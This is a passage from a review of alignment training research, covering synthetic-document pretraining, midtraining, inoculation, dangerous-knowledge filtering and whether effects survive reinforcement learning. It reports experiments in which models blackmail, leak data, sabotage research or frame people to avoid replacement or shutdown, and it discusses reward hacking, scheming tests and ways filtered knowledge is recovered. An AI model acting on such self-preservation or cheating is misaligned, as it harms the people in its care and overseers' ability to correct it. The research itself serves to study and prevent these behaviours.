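Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found much stronger evidence for starting early. They inserted comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. The comments were written in the first person, as if by an assistant judging the text against a written constitution. A typical comment was 53 tokens long, and together they added about 0.5% to the corpus. The researchers trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only during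 midtraining, then fine-tuned both identically on 300,000 conversations in the style of that assistant.

The model trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. Adding the comments only in midtraining made no difference in these dilemmas. The advantage of starting early was about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Midtraining alone was at least as good for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

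These results may not contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose test resembled their synthetic documents. Seeing the documents late in training might be enough to teach a model what to do in the situations they describe. For a model to apply values in unfamiliar situations, it might need to see those values alongside many kinds of text, which pretraining provides and midtraining mostly doesn't. But this is only one possible explanation, because the experiments also differ in the form of the text and in post-training. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the fine-tuning conversations didn't match the imagined assistant, and they didn't use RL afterwards.

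If early exposure matters more as the pretraining budget grows, researchers can't rely on cheap midtraining experiments to measure how well the approach works at its best. Each serious attempt would need a new pretraining run, which few organisations could pay for at the size of today's leading models.

### Explaining the examples before giving them

Fine-tuning examples often fit several values equally well. Model spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is meant to determine which one the model learns. In their cheese experiment, they trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned them on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items even in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about loyalty to America took more pro-American positions on economic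 and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

Training history was predictive here in the strict sense, since a test about cheese could not have told the two models apart.

Li and colleagues then tested the method in a scenario closer to a real danger, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by leaking information or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of one's own end can distort judgement, and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, without tools or long email threads.

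Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, without midtraining, reduced them to 48% and 14%. The advantage over this comparison method was therefore 43 percentage points for the older model and 7 for the newer one. Both models had already gone through their developer's post-training when midtraining began, so the effect of the midtraining documents had to survive only the fine-tuning that followed.

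The advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning data a developer has. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Fine-tuning alone took 10 to 60 times as many examples to match midtraining and fine-tuning combined. In Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning on examples with reasoning matched the combination at the largest dataset sizes, where both methods reduced harmful actions to nearly zero.

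The test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference. Or the documents may only speed up learning that enough examples would produce anyway, in which case a company with plenty of data gains little from them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not scale to reasoning training with much more compute, and call for harder tests. Another reason for caution is that 164 contrary examples undid most of the effect of a charter in Baines and colleagues' trading experiment. OpenAI's midtraining experiment and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* give more direct evidence about what happens under RL.

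### Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to reproduce this approach in Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They wrote a short list of good traits and used it to generate data for midtraining and fine-tuning. The midtraining data consisted of blog posts, emails, Reddit threads and research papers set in a world where Gemini has these traits. The fine-tuning data consisted of chat examples in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning them.

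The tests used situations quite unlike the chat examples, which were single exchanges about difficult advice. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model played a client with delusions and tried to make the therapist confirm them. Another test gave the model tools and put it under strong pressure to meet a target by breaking a rule. A third was a version of the email-agent test, and in a fourth, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to provoke a violation of a particular trait.

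The chat examples improved results on all four tests, with gains the team describes as mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chat examples. But the team spent many weeks getting no positive results from midtraining, and often saw severe losses of capability. They suspect that part of the problem was starting from a model already trained to chat, because the documents wiped out some of its basic chat skills. They got better results when they started from a pretrained model and fine-tuned it after midtraining.

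Midtrained models learned to state the traits before they learned to act on them. The researchers asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched their list of traits. Midtrained models scored much higher than models trained only on chat examples. In early attempts, though, the models that could state the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues' trading experiment showed a similar gap between a model's statements and its actions.

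*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes why documents might generalise better than chat examples. The argument is that question-and-answer pairs let a model pick up patterns tied to a particular context, whereas learning from unstructured documents requires it to extract more general concepts. The Gemini work suggests that this advantage, if it exists, is hard to obtain in practice, but it is an informal report without controlled comparisons for most of its advice. Chat examples belong to post-training, so their success in Gemini gives little support for changing what a model reads earlier in training.

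### Protection against later bad training

A good alignment prior would be more useful to developers if it protected the model when later training went wrong. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four developed emergent misalignment, and none of the pretraining conditions consistently reduced it, including the one with millions of documents about aligned AI.

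Members of the same group then tried a more targeted approach on a much larger model, using documents that gave the model an explanation for bad behaviour before it encountered any. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to name a "quarantine" mode. The token had no earlier meaning, so the model could learn about it only from synthetic documents. These documents showed AI systems giving harmful answers in quarantine mode, with notes explaining that the same systems behave well elsewhere.

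The researchers trained the base model on 300 million tokens of such documents, mixed with an equal amount of its original pretraining data. They then trained it to chat, using 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned quarantine mode. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky advice with a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

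A model trained on documents covering several kinds of unsafe behaviour gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts during fine-tuning but no documents. On six broader tests, misalignment was 17% instead of 41%. The documents must have caused the difference, because the system prompts alone didn't reduce misalignment. Documents about rogue AI systems or malicious users also helped, even though they didn't focus on the kind of advice used in fine-tuning. The documents also reduced misalignment somewhat after RL.

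Despite this, developers have little reason to adopt the method yet. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, led to less risky advice and about the same level of emergent misalignment. It also better preserved the harmless behaviours that the examples taught, such as answering in German. With the quarantine method, prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the special token. The method's benefit also didn't carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to training settings, so the results show no clear trend with size.

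*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about reward hacking did not protect it against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The roughly 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) presented it as compatible with being aligned because it helps developers find and repair the flaws. The model had already gone through post-training, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, whereas O'Brien and colleagues updated all the weights of a base model. Either difference might matter, but no experiment has tested them separately.

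O'Brien, who worked on both Geodesic papers, has written in online comments that it is unclear whether self-fulfilling misalignment becomes stronger or weaker in larger models. He also doubts that it is the most important risk. More encouragingly, his group's 120-billion-parameter model acted on what the synthetic documents taught it and was as capable as a version trained without them.

### Adding, removing and writing text

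Filtering text about AI differs from filtering dangerous knowledge, which aims to keep the model from learning something. A model trained on almost no text about AI still has to act as an AI assistant, with little information about how one behaves. In the aligned documents, by contrast, the AI system often considers the harmful action before rejecting it, so the model learns to recognise the temptation.

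The keyword filter was also crude. Tice and colleagues designed it to miss as little as possible, and it removed texts such as a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. Combining filtering with aligned documents reduced the base model's misaligned choices to 4%, from 9% with aligned documents alone, but this advantage largely disappeared after post-training. Adding text was cheap, at around $500 for a billion synthetic tokens.

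Filtering may still be worthwhile for a few subjects. Tice and colleagues mention detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will read detailed post-mortems of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody knows how much reading such material would help a misaligned model.

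Fiction has done poorly so far. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of public-domain stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind and steadfast AI companion. They also tried stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents about specific scenarios. Most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, and few of these stories involve the kind of high-stakes choice in the test. The scenario documents also had the advantage of resembling the test, so this comparison doesn't show that fiction is a poor way to teach character in general.

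Explanations seem to help more than bare rules. Li and colleagues compared a specification containing five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but the version with explanations was better at keeping models from reinterpreting their safety policies to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

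Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view from their failed attempts. Their best results came from a document that explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. They recommend deciding, before generating a text, which trait it should show, what Gemini does in it, and how the reader learns why Gemini does it. For teams with a limited budget, they suggest saving the most capable model for criticising and rewriting drafts.

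### How failures look

Synthetic data can teach a model something that no single example contains. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and in each training example, asking was sensible. But because nearly every example called for clarification, the trained model asked for it all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?".

The team now uses a language model to search batches of data for patterns that recur too often. One common pattern in their documents was a character who complains about Gemini, then suddenly realises Gemini was right. They think such stories were a confusing training signal. Another was an opening sentence that validated the user's feelings. Removing the examples with this pattern reduced the share of the model's answers that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but it didn't change the model's safety score, which measured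 how often it confirmed a client's delusions.

Some failures appear only in longer conversations. Tice and colleagues used only single-question tests, which can't reveal that a model gives in whenever a user pushes back. The auditor in the Gemini experiments could escalate, retreat or change its approach after each answer, and the team found it the most useful guide for improving their method.

Developers can also mistake a loss of skill for a change in values. The synthetic chat examples for Gemini contained no tool use, and training on them without ordinary chat data sometimes made the model worse at using tools. An agent that can't operate its tools will break fewer rules in a test of whether it breaks them to reach a target, and it may invent a reason for not acting that reads like a principled refusal. A developer should check that the model can still complete harmless tasks with the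 same tools before crediting new training text with a fall in harmful actions.

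## Removing dangerous material from training data

Later training can erase a trained disposition, but a gap in knowledge closes only when the model finds, infers or learns the missing facts. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model less honest if bluffing sometimes gets a better score, but it can't teach the model the result of a laboratory experiment.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on dispositions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. When they attacked models from one of those studies themselves, the filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to produce abuse or to try to help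 with a harmful request, so it can learn the tendency almost anywhere in its training data. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons development. They tested the models on relatively harmless stand-in questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark.

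The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the corpus. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, then classifies the rest. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes everything the blocklist flags, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents.

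The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small added weights that scramble the model's internal activity whenever it processes dangerous text, so the knowledge stays in the model but becomes hard to use. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary questions, and neither reduced general capability much. Filtering was better when the model had to rate each answer separately, and circuit breaking was better on multiple choice. Multiple-choice scores are not very reliable here, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the original benchmark.

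The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered knowledge. The Wikipedia result is more relevant to a developer worried about routine later training, because it shows that unrelated training can restore suppressed knowledge.

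The experiment did not include training the models as assistants or any RL. The 305 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the data the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than the extra compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

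### Filtering in larger models

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers also found that a classifier's test results can mislead. The classifier that did best on synthetic documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, and when they added it as a second stage, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than an unfiltered one.

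Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which spares the harmless parts of a text. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with document filtering, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of that model's compute. To match the largest model trained with token filtering, it would need less than a seven-thousandth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

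*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The paper suggests that a small model's progress in any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can learn from other text. In a larger model, more of the progress comes from knowledge specific to that subject, which the filter withholds.

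A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering may help because the model learns to separate familiar vocabulary from unfamiliar, although the filtered models struggled to tell one medical specialty from another.

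Filters miss some dangerous material, and this could reverse the trend. Even a small rise in labelling errors made Rathi and Radford's filter much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated, but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. A filter that misses one bad document in a thousand therefore becomes less adequate as the corpus expands. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which concerns filtering for quality, reports that large enough models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefit of filtering might grow with model size and then shrink, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.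 These experiments all used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they can't show at what size the benefit would start to shrink.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

Filtering produces a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers with good reason to ask for it. Gradient routing avoids this by keeping the dangerous text in the corpus and reserving a small part of the network for what the model learns from it. In the version by Shilov and colleagues, text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights. The developer turns these weights off for some of the text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All remaining text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, or keeps them for trusted users.

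This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mainly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia, the method required about 5% extra compute.

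Roland and colleagues trained a model with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run produced five versions of the model, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models separately. The researchers do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that from open models of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters that had already finished pretraining. These models consist partly of many small subnetworks, called experts, and activate only a few for each token. The researchers added new experts, moved the dangerous knowledge into them, and cut them out. This lowered one Qwen model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 32.4%. After 250 million tokens of standard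 fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 42.8%. With the best competing method, which suppresses knowledge without removing any part of the network, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

However, their procedure reattaches the new experts before this fine-tuning and removes them again before release, so the experts can absorb what the model relearns. The result is encouraging for a developer's own post-training, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an outsider downloads the cut-down model and fine-tunes it without those experts.

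*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to dispositions. It adds removable adapters to a frozen pretrained model and directs unwanted behaviour into one of them during RL. Like inoculation prompting, this addresses a bad habit as the model acquires it, so the developer doesn't need a good habit from pretraining to last through RL.

### Four ways the gap can close

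A model with a search engine can look up what the filter removed. More capable models make this worse because they search more persistently and understand more of what they find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user with the same search tool could look up the material without the model, so the added danger depends on how hard the material is to find. To measure this, a tester can give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same tasks, with search on and off. If the filtered model does worse than the unfiltered one only when search is off, the filter does not protect a product that includes search.

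Users can also paste the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the supplied text. The questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had the abstract, so they tested reading more than expertise. A filtered model might still fail at a long task that requires background knowledge the user didn't think to supply. Larger models will probably need less help, and a tester can check this by supplying less and less material and recording when the filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one.

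Re-derivation is harder to study. A filter can delete every statement of a fact but leave clues that let a model infer it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". The model could then say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where both were tested, which suggests that the problem grows with scale, but both models were unreliable and are now old. Inferring a city from thousands of distances is also much easier than inferring a laboratory method from general biology. Current models can reason for a long time before answering, which gives them another way to work out missing facts. A tester could remove a harmless result from the training data, keep the evidence for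 it, and see whether the model's answers about it improve with more time to reason.

An attacker can deliberately teach a model the removed facts in later training, and a developer can do so by accident. For example, a developer who filters the pretraining corpus undoes that work by adding unfiltered scientific papers in midtraining. Filtering is less reliable for skills than for facts, because a model can also learn skills through practice. RL on programming tasks might teach a model to find security flaws even if it had never read about them, but it would not teach the model virology.

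The evidence is mixed on whether filtering withstands deliberate retraining better in larger models. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each filtered model on the same half a million tokens and found that larger models recovered less, partly because half a million tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's training. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. They also found a smaller advantage for document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* did. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a standard suppression method, though undoing token removal took 13 times as many. A developer can track accidental relearning by repeating the knowledge test after every training stage. To track deliberate relearning, the developer can fine-tune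 a copy of the model on relevant text and count the tokens it needs to catch up.

### Open weights and monitored interfaces

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article accompanying the paper, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors. Filtering is therefore one of the few protections that can remain in an open model after release. But the people who download the model also control its search tools, prompts and further training, and nobody monitors them, so filtering mainly makes misuse harder. It may stop someone with little money or expertise, but not a well-funded laboratory that can assemble its own training data.

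A company that serves a model through an interface can restrict search, scan prompts and refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs. Filtering adds a safeguard that still works if a jailbreak gets past the others or somebody steals the weights. It may also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitor more to read. The company could also offer the filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to give trusted users a filtered model with access to a database of the removed material.

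Developers have disclosed little about their own filters. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future training. In a thread on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one participant worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. Another asked which companies did so, because they had seen little on the subject from open-source developers.

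### When filtering keeps its value

Filtering could still limit the harm a model could do even if prolonged RL erased every good disposition it had gained in pretraining, because a model that stopped being honest would not thereby gain knowledge of virology. Filtering depends entirely on training history, but it depends on what the model has learned, while work on dispositions depends on whether those dispositions persist. Evidence that dispositions don't persist is therefore not, by itself, a reason to stop funding filtering.

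The case for filtering is strongest when the dangerous knowledge is precise, appears in few documents, is hard to find by searching, and is hard to infer from what remains in the corpus. The developer also has to filter every later stage of training as carefully as the first, including any training after release. If the model is open, filtering depends on likely misusers lacking the data or expertise to restore the knowledge; if people use the model through an interface, the company must control what search tools and uploaded files can supply. Filtering protects much less against skills a model can learn by practice, or against harms that require no special knowledge, such as deceiving the people who supervise it.

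## Checking whether early training data still matters after reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues found that training on texts about well-behaved AI had a benefit that mostly survived fine-tuning and DPO, but their models never went through reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an experiment on whether such texts still matter after RL. OpenAI found little effect except on questions that resembled the texts, while Anthropic found that the benefit survived.

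### The retention ratio

To measure how much of an early effect survives, a researcher needs two models with different training histories and identical post-training. The researcher tests both models before post-training and again afterwards. The retention ratio is the difference between them after post-training, divided by the difference before it:

retention ratio = (A_after − B_after) / (A_before − B_before).

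A ratio of 1 means the gap is unchanged, and 0 means the effect has disappeared. The ratio is above 1 if the gap has grown, and negative if the gap between the two models has reversed direction.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered base model made misaligned choices 44.7% of the time, and the model trained with aligned documents did so 9.2% of the time, a gap of 35.5 percentage points. After post-training, with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 41.0% and 12.4%, a gap of 28.6 points. The retention ratio is 28.6/35.5, or 0.81.

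The ratio depends heavily on the system prompt. The prompts for the base models all began by saying that the model was an AI, so the closest match after post-training is the prompt that says only that the model is an AI assistant. The ratio falls to 0.68 if both post-trained models are instead told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to 0.61 with no description of the assistant. Comparing scores from different prompts can also exaggerate the effect of post-training. The unfiltered model's rate appears to fall by 11 points if the later score comes from the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, but by less than 4 under the closest match.

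The table gives ratios calculated from the paper's appendix with the closest matching prompts. Each row compares one model with the unfiltered model. Matched questions are those for which the researchers had generated synthetic documents.

| Change to the training text | Gap before, matched questions (points) | Gap after, matched questions (points) | Ratio, matched questions | Ratio, unmatched questions |
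|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents throughout | −35.5 | −28.6 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | −38.7 | −20.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Aligned documents in a short extra stage | −43.8 | −26.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Text about AI removed | −13.8 | −9.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | +6.1 | −14.2 | −2.3 | Not meaningful |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | +22.5 | +5.8 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
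| Misaligned documents in a short extra stage | +28.8 | +6.5 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Post-training preserved much more of the benefit of aligned documents than of the harm from misaligned ones. This makes sense if post-training generally pushes models towards good behaviour, because it would then counteract the harm but not the benefit. The effect of aligned documents lasted better when they appeared throughout training. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

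The ratio becomes meaningless when the first gap is close to zero, as it was for the misaligned documents on unmatched questions, where the two base models differed by half a point. It can also be small when the remaining difference still matters. In the earlier example of an alignment prior, the two models' rates fell to about 0.8% and 0.1%. The ratio would be only 0.02, but one model would still misbehave about eight times as often as the other. Researchers should therefore publish the rates alongside the ratio.

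The third weakness matters most for RL. A base model usually can't carry out long tasks with tools, so researchers often have no score from before RL on realistic agent tests. If two finished models behave the same, RL may have erased an earlier difference, or the documents may never have affected that kind of behaviour.

### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, describes a test of the same synthetic documents in a pipeline modelled on the company's own. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set.

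All three then went through the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The finished models performed about equally well on science and programming tests.

The first tests were Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble the documents. Of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had. The differences were even smaller on the unmatched questions.

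Seven chat tests were less like the documents. One checked whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Another resampled the last answer in real ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deception. On five of the seven, it made little difference whether the AI systems in the documents had behaved well or badly. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs.

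Both models did at least as well as the model trained without the documents on all seven chat tests, and substantially better on the blackmail and well-being tests. So training on documents about AI alignment seems to have helped, but how the AI in them behaved mostly didn't matter. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents made alignment a more prominent concept for the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour during RL. If so, training history would still be predictive under the definition used here. But if the persona account were right, documents about badly behaved AIs should have made the model worse.

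The agent tests differed most from the training documents. Some came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and measured whether a model secretly broke rules or underperformed on purpose. Others set programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents.

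More RL had a larger effect than the documents on both the chat and agent tests. Scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, even though the RL included no safety training.

The experiment is good evidence that this set of documents, in this amount, doesn't reliably improve how an agent behaves after reasoning RL. It is weaker evidence that RL erases early effects in general, because the agent results don't show whether the documents affected agent behaviour before RL. OpenAI's researchers also didn't check whether the documents made the models better at recognising tests. If the documents did, some of the improvement on the chat tests could reflect evaluation awareness instead of better conduct.

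### Anthropic's "Teaching Claude why"

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to fix this. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools, and that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

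#### Training close to the test

The researchers measured misalignment with three honeypots, scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first tried to reduce misalignment by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens) in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

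They then wrote new responses using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it also explained why. The best version reduced misalignment to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

Another dataset worked just as well with only 3 million tokens, though it looked much less like the test. It consists of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the assistant has no chance to misbehave as an agent. In the last and most important step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

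Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broad automated audit covering other kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios close to the test improved results on that test but did not improve audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic trained partly on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a test therefore makes it much less informative about how a model behaves in other situations.

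These chat examples belong to post-training, so their success doesn't show that the effects of early data last. They are still a baseline that earlier methods should match, because they use 3 million tokens of advice rather than hundreds of millions of tokens of documents.

#### Constitution documents and stories

To test the effect of earlier data, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents, then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts so that the models could hold a conversation. The documents included blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and fictional stories about AI systems that act in line with it.

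A dataset of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large dataset with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased the data to 350 million tokens. The 1% from the advice data isn't directly comparable with these figures, because it is an average over three honeypots in a model that had already been through Anthropic's safety training.

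Stories worked better here than they had for Tice and colleagues. Adding about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many described difficult but ordinary conversations unrelated to blackmail. They showed how the AI reached its decisions, coped with criticism and stayed calm. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and Tice and colleagues suspect their own 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too weak to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

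A model could memorise the constitution without taking on its values. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, which suggests they learned more than the wording. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

#### Whether the lead survived

The researchers then prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line:

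- one fine-tuned only on generic chat and agent data
- one trained on constitution documents, then on the same generic data
- one trained on constitution documents, then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- one trained on constitution documents, then on answers about the model's own values.

All four went through RL in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The researchers tracked their behaviour in the honeypots, their answers about the constitution and their results in a small version of the automated audit. They report that the documents' benefit persisted through RL and that combining the documents with RL produced a better final model.

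This was a fairly demanding test in one respect, because the researchers picked the environments they thought most likely to reduce misalignment, which gave the version without documents a good chance to catch up. But the RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents described, so the result doesn't show what happens when RL rewards only whether a program runs, or when a model can score higher by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its scoring in environments that encourage it. The finding also doesn't give a retention ratio to compare with the 0.81, because the lead could have shrunk even though it survived.

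Anthropic has used these techniques in every commercial model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen alignment improve. It also improved its RL environments and rewards over the same period, so we can't tell from these models how much the documents contributed.

### Why the two laboratories could differ

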